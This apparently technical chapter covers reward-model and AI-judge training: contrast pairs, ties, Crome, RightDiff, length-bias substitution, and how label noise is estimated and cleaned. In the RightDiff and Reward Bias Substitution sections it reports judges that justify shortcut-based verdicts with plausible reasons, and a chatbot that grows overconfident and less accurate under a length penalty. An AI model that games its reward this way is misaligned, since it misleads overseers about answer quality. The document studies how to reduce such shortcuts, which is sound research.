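The minimal pair increases the weight on the right feature but doesn't change the weight on length. It helps indirectly, because once facts explain more of the labels, pairs like the first one change every weight less, including the one on length.

For a tie, developers average the losses for the two possible labels, −½[log sigmoid(*d*) + log sigmoid(−*d*)], where *d* is the difference between the two scores. This average is lowest when the scores are equal. The five-page version initially scores 0.45 points higher than the two-page version, so training reduces the weight on length. Choosing the winner at random has the same effect on average, because training changes the model more when the label contradicts its preference.

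The goal-reversal pair lowers both weights, because a fixed preference for either memo would get one of the two labels wrong. A real evaluator also reads the goal, so it can match both labels.

### Choosing the ties that matter

The evaluator learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both versions the same score. Moya and colleagues therefore suggest training first on ordinary pairs, then scoring a pool of possible ties and keeping those with the largest score differences. They prove that this is the best choice when only the scores are known, provided that few ties are added and the style differences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution.

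The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning a small Llama model with DPO on two tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and star rating, but in the training data it also tended to do well on seven irrelevant fields, including the building's age. In the other, the safer of two answers always won and usually contained more emojis. They reversed these patterns in the tests, so that a model relying on them would do badly.

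On hotels, 500 ties chosen by score difference gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers knew exactly which features were irrelevant and could change only those. With real memos, a large score difference could instead mean that the rewrite dropped a fact, so the ties with the largest differences most need checking.

### Reversing the goal

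In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to build a dataset of goal-reversal pairs, with 10,167 for training and 1,000 for testing. In one pair, the user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of pizzerias. The first is preferred if the criterion is nutritional facts, and the second if it is the effect on the food industry. In another version of the dataset, a short story about the user's situation replaces the criterion.

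The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs and some ordinary ones. The table shows its accuracy on four tests.

| Test | Before training, goal hidden | Before training, goal shown | After training, goal shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal pairs with a stated criterion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversal pairs with a user's situation | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
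| Preference Bench | 89.4% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

On the reversal pairs, an evaluator that can't see the goal has to guess. Preference Bench also gives a criterion for each pair, but the reward model was right 89.4% of the time without seeing the criterion. A developer who used only that benchmark couldn't tell whether an evaluator uses the goal.

Pitis and colleagues tested whether evaluators follow the goal by adding an instruction to prefer poor answers. An evaluator that followed it would match almost none of the usual labels on Preference Bench, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model matched 86.5% of them. The fine-tuned reward model matched 29.3%, down from 50.5% before training, so training made it more responsive to the goal, though it still often failed to follow it.

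The 98.5% score probably overstates how well the model understands goals. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers to fit the criteria, and the researchers deliberately made the pairs easy to judge. An evaluator might often pick the better answer by matching words. For example, the answer about economics uses the word "economic". The gain on Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built, is smaller but still substantial.

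Developers can use the same idea to test an existing evaluator. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a model examples of a user's preferences, then reverses those examples without changing the two answers the model judges. The share of correct verdicts that also reverse shows how much the stated preferences affect the model.

### Crome: editing one quality at a time

Style-only pairs are hard to make if the developer doesn't know which shortcuts the evaluator uses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Crome, that doesn't require knowing the shortcuts. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that should decide the winner, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, which gives a pair with a known winner.

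These pairs aren't perfectly minimal, because adding a missing cost to a memo also makes it longer. The evaluator could still learn partly to reward length. To counter this, Crome puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the question is about bin collections, neither flood memo helps, so the longer one shouldn't score higher. Like goal-reversal pairs, these ties make the evaluator rely less on features it rewards regardless of the goal.

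The researchers added both kinds of pair to UltraFeedback, a set of ordinary preference pairs. They kept only the added pairs that an existing reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence. They compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons that use answers to other questions. The table shows RewardBench scores for a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
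|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and Crome did worse than RRM on Chat Hard. For an evaluator that read both answers together, the overall scores were 81.2 with the original pairs, 82.5 with RRM and 87.8 with Crome.

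reWordBench tests for shortcuts more directly by changing answers in ways that shouldn't affect the winner, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The evaluator that read both answers was up to 9.1 points more accurate with Crome than with RRM, and did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But the changes still lowered its accuracy by about 20% with Crome, compared with 22% with RRM, so Crome made the evaluator better overall but only slightly less sensitive to harmless changes.

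Every version of Crome trained with ties was more robust than one trained only on the edited pairs. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench result. The best reWordBench result came from ties made by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style. Simple paraphrases are riskier as ties, because a model may change the content while rewording it.

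### RightDiff: rewarding the right reasons

A generative judge can also use a shortcut and then write a respectable reason for its verdict. Chen and colleagues designed a method, RightDiff, that trains a judge to work out which differences matter before it chooses. The judge does this in four stages, all in one response:

1. It lists up to six differences between the documents, with a short quotation from each. It marks a difference as material if it affects how useful the document is, and otherwise as immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
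2. It turns the material differences into a few criteria, without saying which document meets them.
3. It compares the documents on each criterion separately.
4. It weighs the results and names the winner. One serious failure can outweigh several small advantages.

For the flood memos, the judge might mark the missing cost as material and the extra headings as immaterial. Its criterion would be "gives the cost of the barrier", and Memo A would do better on it.

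Chen and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, write examples of this process. The larger model was not given the labels, and it wrote the criteria from the list of differences without access to the documents. Otherwise, it could have chosen a winner first and written criteria to suit that choice. The researchers discarded examples that named the wrong winner or contained false quotations, then trained the judge to imitate 50,000 of the rest.

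Next, they had the judge assess each remaining pair eight times. They kept the pairs it got right two to six times, so that GRPO could compare correct and wrong verdicts on each pair. They used 5,000 of these pairs for reinforcement learning.

The reward checks the reasons as well as the verdict. For each pair, the larger model's material differences and criteria become a list of *K* reference points. Another model matches the judge's points to this list and gives each match a score from 0 to 1. Each point can match only one reference point, and only the judge's first *K* points count. The reward is

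*R* = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (sum of the match scores / *K*).

Suppose the list has three points: Memo B omits the cost, omits the alternatives, and is vague about the flood risk. A judge picks Memo A and mentions the cost (match score 1), the alternatives (0.8) and the headings (0). Its reward is 1.8/3 = 0.6. If it picked Memo A only because of the headings, or gave all the right reasons but picked Memo B, its reward would be 0. Two correct judgments can therefore earn different rewards, so GRPO can still train the judge when all eight verdicts are correct.

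The table compares the results of an 8-billion-parameter judge under different rewards. "Correct without the right evidence" means the judge named the labelled winner, but its reasons didn't match the reference points.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct without the right evidence | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Then reward for the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 2.5 |
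| Then verdict and evidence rewards added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Full reward, but no limit on points | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Full reward, but points can match repeatedly | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict raised the RewardBench score by 1.2 points, so a developer using that benchmark alone would have thought the training had worked. But the RM-Bench score fell by 1.7 points, and correct verdicts without the right evidence nearly doubled. We would expect both changes if the judge had started to rely more on style.

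The full reward improved all three measures. Adding the two rewards worked less well than multiplying them, because the judge could still earn credit for plausible reasons after choosing the wrong document. Without a limit on how many differences it could list, the judge listed about eight per pair, apparently because a longer list was more likely to include a match.

The fall to 5.1% is weaker evidence than the RM-Bench result. Another model wrote the reference points, and training rewarded the judge for matching points of that kind, so some improvement on this measure was almost guaranteed. The reference points may also be wrong or incomplete. The filters checked that the quotations were genuine and that the verdict matched the label, but a judgment can pass both checks and still give a poor reason. RM-Bench is independent of the reference points, and the full method scored 2.6 points higher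 on it than imitation alone.

Chen and colleagues also used the judge to label pairs for training a chatbot with DPO. On AlpacaEval, the chatbot's length-corrected win rate rose from 36.2% to 42.5%, slightly above the 41.5% it reached with labels from an ordinary Skywork reward model. The researchers tested only Qwen-based judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger judges may benefit less or need less help finding the right differences. The method is slower than using a reward model because the judge has to write out all four stages.

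A judge can also avoid being swayed by style without writing out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that their judge outperforms all open reward models, but their comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The model in that family built on Qwen3-8B averages 82.6 on RM-Bench, while RightDiff, which uses the same base model, averages 76.1.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

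An evaluator that no longer rewards length may rely more on another feature that correlates with winning. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed how this can happen in training. They used GRPO to train a small Llama chatbot against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each word fragment in an answer. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 fragments, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training caused neither change in confidence nor in accuracy. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to prefer answers that sound certain.

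A correction can also look successful only because of how the developer measures it. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that adjusts rewards for length after training. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment, and in three of those four the new bias was larger than the original. Best-of-N sampling also compares answers to the same prompt, so the second measurement is the one that matters there.

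The researchers also prove that no score on a fixed set of test documents can always distinguish a real correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every document. The result depends partly on which model the developer trains with the evaluator, because different models produce different kinds of answer. The researchers reviewed 30 published studies of such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a new bias.

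They advise using the evaluator on at least two different models, either to choose among their answers or to train them briefly, and measuring what changes. For council memos, a developer could have each model write 32 drafts on a new subject and use the evaluator to pick one. The developer would then compare the chosen and rejected drafts for length, stated certainty and flattery, and ask an official whether the chosen ones are more useful for the vote.

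## How often are labels wrong or ambiguous, and what does that do?

Some labels mark the wrong document as better, and others mark a winner in pairs where careful judges would disagree. Published estimates of the share of bad labels range from about 1% to 48%, partly because researchers use "noise" to mean several different things.

### Four kinds of doubtful label

| Kind | Example with the flood-barrier memos | What happens if the developer asks more people |
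|---|---|---|
| Slip | An official misses the cost because it is in an annex, and picks the other memo. | Most of them notice the cost and outvote the mistake. |
| Patterned error | Officials in a hurry pick the longer memo, although the shorter one is more use to the councillor. | They repeat the mistake. |
| Difference of values | Both memos are complete. One concentrates on the homes at risk and the other on the council's debt, and officials disagree about which matters more. | They divide in the same way. |
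| Vague goal | The goal is only "a good memo about the barrier". One official has the councillor in mind and another has the residents. | They stay divided until the developer rewrites the goal. |

Slips and patterned errors are label noise, because one memo serves the goal better and the label names the other. Differences of values and vague goals produce ambiguous pairs, in which neither label is a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, but it counts disagreement over unclear instructions as noise, because the developer can remove it by clarifying the instructions. The causes can also combine, since people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in consistently different ways (*Beyond Consensus*, 2026).

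Software bugs can also produce wrong labels on a large scale. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that nobody noticed until months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Some researchers treat a difference of values as an error. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two pairs of chatbot answers. In the first, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and the losing answer moves it to 2 PM, so almost everyone should pick the same winner. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other offers reassurance. The paper assumes that the practical answer is truly better, so it treats a preference for reassurance as noise. A developer could just as well say that the goal doesn't determine which answer is better.

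*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines which causes of disagreement between labellers are most common. It uses MultiPref, where four labellers judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Labellers picked opposite winners in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to identify the causes. The table shows the main ones, and a pair can have more than one.

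| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the answer should be | 10% | 10% |

Disputes about refusals were also common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2. Only the "mistakes" row resembles labeller error, because it covers mistakes that some labellers missed or thought unimportant. The researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the causes, so the percentages are rough.

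The most common cause was length, which earlier examples treated as a shortcut. An official who rewards padding is wrong if the goal specifies that the councillor has five minutes to read, but when the goal doesn't mention the reader's time, two officials can reasonably disagree about whether the longer memo is better.

Reward models tend to pick a clear winner even when labellers don't agree on one. Zhang and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on MultiPref. On average, it gave its preferred answer an 84% chance of winning when the labellers agreed on the winner, and a 76% chance when most of them had called the pair a tie. A model they trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when labellers agreed, and 1.34 points apart when each answer had labellers who strongly preferred it.

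### From agreement rates to error rates

Developers rarely know the right answers, so they often judge their labels by how much the labellers agree. Suppose every pair does have a right answer, and two judges each get it wrong with probability *e*, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*a* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

Solving for the error rate gives *e* = (1 − √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

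| Agreement rate | Implied error rate of each judge |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 73% | 16% |
| 63% | 25% |
| 56% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |

In 2022, OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each pair has one correct answer, and the labellers made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each of them was wrong on about 16% of pairs.

These assumptions often fail. If one judge is better than the other, the agreement rate *a* determines only the product (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂) = 2*a* − 1, not the individual error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂. Wu cites an agreement rate of 63% between researchers and labellers for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. That fits an error rate of 25% for both groups, but it also fits researchers who are never wrong and labellers who are wrong 37% of the time.

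Pairs also differ in difficulty, so the same agreement rate can come from different error rates. Labellers would agree on 73% of pairs if each had a 16% chance of getting any pair wrong. They would also agree on 73% if they were always right on 46% of pairs and guessed on the other 54%, since they would agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones. Their average error rate would then be 27%. If errors are independent and no pair misleads people more than half the time, the true error rate is between 16% and 27%.

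Shared mistakes are more serious because they raise agreement. If both officials always pick the longer memo, they agree on every pair, and the formula gives an error rate of zero no matter how often the longer memo is worse. Differences in values make the estimated error rate too high. If the 27% of InstructGPT comparisons on which labellers disagreed were all matters of taste, nobody made a mistake on them.

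A labeller's sensible explanation is weak evidence that the dataset recorded the right choice, so asking for explanations isn't a reliable way to catch slips. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They didn't report the swap in 91% of those cases. One participant, after choosing between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. The page showed only one answer, and people may have trusted it over their own memory, so they wouldn't necessarily reverse 91% of their choices if they judged the pairs again.

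### Estimates for public datasets

Pan, Yang and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab to estimate the noise in five public datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. Their paper, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), also introduces SelectiveRM, a training method that ignores suspicious labels.

| Dataset | What the dataset's labels describe | Labels flagged |
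|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | How harmful one answer is | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | How helpful one answer is | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | How good one answer is overall | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Which of two answers is better | 39.0% |
| SHP | Which of two Reddit comments readers preferred | 47.8% |

A flagged label may be correct, because the classifier may have made the mistake. The classifier can also miss labels that are wrong. If a bug or a bias affects many labels in the same way, the classifier may learn to predict the same wrong labels.

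The jump from 6% to 39% coincides with the change from rating one answer to comparing two. SelectiveRM uses a label for each answer, so it can't use comparisons directly. Pan and colleagues don't explain how they converted the comparisons, but they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they probably labelled every preferred answer as good and every rejected answer as bad.

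That conversion would produce flags even if every comparison were correct. Suppose a developer pairs memos at random. A memo that is better than 70% of the others will win 70% of the time, so 30% of memos at that level will be labeled "bad". The most accurate classifier possible would call the top half of memos good and the rest bad, and it would contradict 25% of the labels overall. Cleanlab would flag only the more confident contradictions, but none of the flagged comparisons would be wrong. The problem gets worse when the two answers to each prompt are about equally good, because the label is then almost unrelated to how good either answer is. A classifier with no useful information will contradict about half the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP.

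Other estimates fall between these extremes. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected earlier results and put typical noise at 20% to 40%. For example, crowd workers' choices on MT-Bench differed from the reference labels in 19% to 37% of cases. These are disagreement rates, so they include ambiguous pairs and mistakes in the reference labels.

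### What random flips do

Suppose the better of two memos would win a fraction *p* of careful comparisons, and a fault in the labelling software then reverses a fraction *e* of all labels at random. The better memo keeps (1 − *e*)*p* of the labels and gains *e*(1 − *p*) that should have gone to the other memo. The developer therefore sees it win with probability

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

The better memo's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. As long as *e* is below one half, the better memo still wins more often than it loses, so with enough labels the evaluator still ranks it higher, but by a smaller score difference. The table shows the effect on a memo that should win 90% of the time.

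| Labels flipped | Observed win rate | Score difference | Labels needed for a closely matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 × |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 × |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 × |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 × |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column shows how many times as many labels a developer needs to measure a small difference as precisely as without flips. For closely matched memos, flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2*e* but hardly change the random variation in the win rate. That variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many.

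Measuring the size of the difference takes even more labels when a pair is lopsided. If one memo should win 95% of the time, its rare losses indicate how far ahead it is, but a 20% flip rate mixes them with a larger number of false losses. The developer would need about ten times as many labels, instead of 2.8 times. The flips also keep any memo from winning more than 80% of the time, so the score difference can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.4, even if one memo is far better.

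Smaller score differences don't affect best-of-N sampling, but they weaken the reinforcement learning described earlier. With *β* = 1, the score difference of 2.20 makes the better of two otherwise equally likely answers 9 times as likely as the other, while 1.05 makes it only about 3 times as likely. The developer could compensate by weakening the penalty, but would need to know roughly how many labels are wrong.

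*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested the milder kind of error described earlier, which occurs at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Of its 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from those of a noiseless judge. The results still followed the same scaling trend, though a little less closely. The paper's theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons.

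### Experiments with random labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of random labels on a reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better), and replaced some of the labels with random ones. A random label has a three-in-seven chance of favoring the wrong answer, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of all labels.

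| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

With half the labels random, the model lost about 9 points on RewardBench, and with all of them random it did little better than guessing. The smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the RewardBench reasoning score fell to 61.9 with half the labels random but was 72.4 with three-quarters random. The model used a loss designed for graded labels, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model might lose more points or fewer.

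In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, the model scored 84.6 on RewardBench. They call this systematic noise, but the direction of each shift was random, and a shift of one level can't turn a win into a loss. The result shows that the model tolerates mistakes about the strength of a preference, but leaves open whether it tolerates a consistent bias towards the wrong document.

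Benchmarks that only check which answer scores higher can miss much of the effect of wrong labels. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of HH-RLHF's labels and trained two small reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). Reversing 10% lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on the test pairs by only 0.9 points. But its average score difference fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong, and Gemma's fell by half at about 33%. The formula predicts that the difference halves at 25% for close pairs and sooner for lopsided ones, so Gemma's difference shrank more slowly than expected. Gemma was trained on only one pass through the data, which may not have been enough for its scores to settle.

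Reversing 30% of the labels at random also raised the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length from 0.16 to 0.29. Random flips don't favour long answers, so the likely reason is that length is easier to learn from weak evidence than subtler signs of quality are.

Some of the damage from noisy labels comes from the model failing to learn useful information that the labels still contain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of reward model trained on the same 40,000 pairs. With 40% noise, the paper's own design performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained with only 10% to 20% noise.

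### Patterned errors can reverse the winner

More data helps with random flips, but it doesn't help when labellers make the same mistake again and again. Pan and colleagues give a more general form of the flip formula in *CleanRM*, with separate error rates for the two directions. Let *p* be the chance that the longer of two memos wins a careful comparison. Labellers wrongly turn a win for the longer memo into a loss with probability *μ*, and a loss into a win with probability *ν*. The longer memo's observed win rate is then

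*ν* + (1 − *μ* − *ν*)*p*.

The table compares random flips, where *ν* and *μ* are both 20%, with a bias towards length, where *ν* is 40% and *μ* is zero. If the longer memo is better in half of all pairs, a fifth of the labels are wrong in both cases.

| Rate at which the longer memo should win | Observed rate, random flips | Observed rate, bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
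| 20% | 32% | 52% |
| 10% | 26% | 46% |

A long memo that should usually lose still usually loses when labels are flipped at random, but with the bias, a long memo that should win only 20% of the time wins 52% of the time. Any longer memo that should win more than one in six comparisons then wins more than half of them. Collecting more labels with the same bias would not correct the result and would only make the developer more certain of it.

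Methods designed for randomly flipped labels can make results worse when the flips follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped some of Anthropic's labels at random and, in a separate test, flipped labels by length to favour shorter answers. Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed to handle label noise, did worse than ordinary DPO once the length-based flips reached 20%.

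Wu also concentrated the errors in one part of the dataset, reversing the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences or the 30% with the largest. The table shows how often DeBERTa trained on these labels picked a different winner than DeBERTa trained on the original labels.

| Labels reversed | Test pairs with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
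| The 30% of pairs with the largest differences | 23% |
| The 30% of pairs with the smallest differences | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the labels on close pairs did nearly as much damage as making the labels completely random. Wrong labels on obvious differences may do less harm because the evaluator can still learn those differences from the rest of the dataset. If a lopsided pair is wrongly labeled in favor of an incoherent memo, many other pairs will still show that incoherent memos lose. Fewer pairs illustrate the finer distinctions, so the evaluator has few correct examples to offset wrong labels on those.

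Real mistakes also tend to fall on close pairs although, unlike in this test, labellers rarely get all of them wrong. These mistakes are hard to find afterwards because a wrong label on a close pair looks much like a right one. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that no method it tried could undo flipped labels on close pairs.

### Effects on the trained model

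In 2024, Gao and colleagues studied how much wrong labels harm the model trained on them. They used a 770-million-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts or answered users. A much larger reward model supplied the correct labels. The researchers added errors at rates from 5% to 50%, trained the small model on the pairs with DPO, and measured how often the reward model scored the small model's new answers above its original ones.

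When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points of wrong labels lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm when the labels were completely random.

The formula for close pairs helps explain why the decline speeds up. Raising the error rate from zero to 10% is like throwing away 36% of the labels, while raising it from 30% to 40% is like throwing away three-quarters of the useful information that was left.

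Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label noise: labels reversed at random, mistakes made more often on close pairs, and random errors added to the scores. They found no significant difference between the three at the same error rate, and concluded that the rate matters but the type doesn't. None of the three favoured a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors that do.

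A developer who watches only the reward model's scores may not notice the harm from wrong labels. Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to choose the best. When half the training labels were wrong, choosing from more answers did not improve the chosen answers' scores from the reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores for them still rose, as they must when it picks the highest-scoring answer from a larger set.

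### Noisy test labels cap measured accuracy

Wrong labels in a test set make good evaluators look worse than they are. If a fraction *e* of the test labels are wrong at random, an evaluator that picks the truly better document with probability *q* will match the labels at a rate of

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*.

A perfect evaluator therefore has an expected score of 1 − *e*, which is 84% at the 16% error rate implied for InstructGPT's labellers.

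| True accuracy | Measured accuracy with 16% of test labels wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 84% | 73% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% |

Under these assumptions, an evaluator exactly as accurate as one labeller would match 73% of the labels, the same rate at which labellers agree with each other. A more accurate evaluator could score higher, so the agreement rate is not the maximum score, though it is sometimes treated as one. An evaluator that matches 78% of the labels would be right about 91% of the time, which is more often than the people who labelled the test.

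The noise also makes differences between evaluators look smaller. In this example, a true improvement of 10 points appears as about 7. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's test labels are wrong, as the 63% agreement rate would imply, differences appear half as large as they are. The 0.9-point loss that Wu measured after reversing 10% of the training labels could then be a real loss of nearly 2 points.

An evaluator can score above the cap by making the same mistakes as the labellers. The page counter from the previous section would score 100% if the labellers always picked the longer memo. A score well above 1 − *e* is therefore a reason to check for a shared bias, or to doubt the estimate of *e*.

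This lets us check the high estimates for SHP and HH-RLHF. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were wrong at random, even a perfect evaluator could match only about 52% of them. But in the results Gao and colleagues collected, a reward model matched about 74%. Similarly, a 39% error rate in HH-RLHF would limit a perfect evaluator to 61%, but AI judges matched about 70%. The studies may have used different parts of each dataset, and the evaluators may share some of the labellers' biases. Even so, gaps this large suggest that many of Cleanlab's flags came from turning comparisons into labels for single documents.

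## What reduces the harm from bad labels?

A developer can reduce the harm from bad labels by changing how people first judge the pairs, which pairs the model trains on, how labels record the judgments, or the loss function. Changes made earlier in this process tend to need more human work, while later ones need more assumptions about the errors.

### Asking more judges

Suppose three officials judge every pair of memos, and each picks the wrong one 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or all three are, which has probability

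3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and five officials would cut it to 5.8%.

The extra votes could have gone to new pairs. With random errors, a label on a closely matched pair is worth (1 − 2*e*)² of a perfect label, by the formula in the previous section. One official's label is worth 0.36 and a majority of three is worth 0.63, but single labels on three different pairs are worth 1.08 in total. A developer with plenty of unlabelled pairs would do better to label more of them once each. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where errors cap the measured accuracy, or for finding out which pairs people disagree about.

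Voting helps much less when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the worse memo looks so thorough that every official picks it, and that on the other pairs each official errs 11% of the time. Each official is still wrong on 20% of pairs overall, but a majority of three is wrong on 13%, and adding more officials can't bring that below 10%.

AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two judges on a panel of nine. A panel of *n* judges with average error correlation *ρ* is worth roughly *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, which is 2.18 for this panel. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on about 50 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, the expected number would be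 less than one. These judges assigned categories rather than comparing documents, so the correlation may differ for contrast pairs.

### Cleaning 40 million pairs

Most developers start with labels that others collected. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained its main reward models on the 26 million that passed its checks. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by AI.

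The work began with fewer than a million pairs. AI models wrote notes on each one, covering how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge the answers. These notes supplied a goal for pairs that lacked one. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then checked some of the pairs, using search engines to check facts and a model to run any code. They made 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

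The researchers repeated the following cycle eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-verified ones.
2. Look for unverified pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong answer brings in eight similar pairs, a correct answer given with 60% confidence brings in four, and one given with 90% confidence brings in one.
3. Have several AI models label these new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their verdicts.

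They used no further human labels for the remaining tens of millions of pairs. They trained a second reward model on only the human-verified pairs. One of their filters kept a pair if its original label agreed with this second model and with either the main reward model or the AI judges.

The researchers trained reward models on different versions of an earlier, smaller collection to separate the effects of quality and quantity. The table shows average benchmark scores at the start and after eight rounds of adding pairs.

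| Training pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Filtering leaves fewer pairs, so the higher scores in the third row can't come from having more data. With clean labels, adding data raised the score by 8 points over the eight rounds, compared with about 2 points with the original labels. Adding a further 12 million uncleaned pairs barely raised the score. In a separate run, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only about 290,000 cleaned pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

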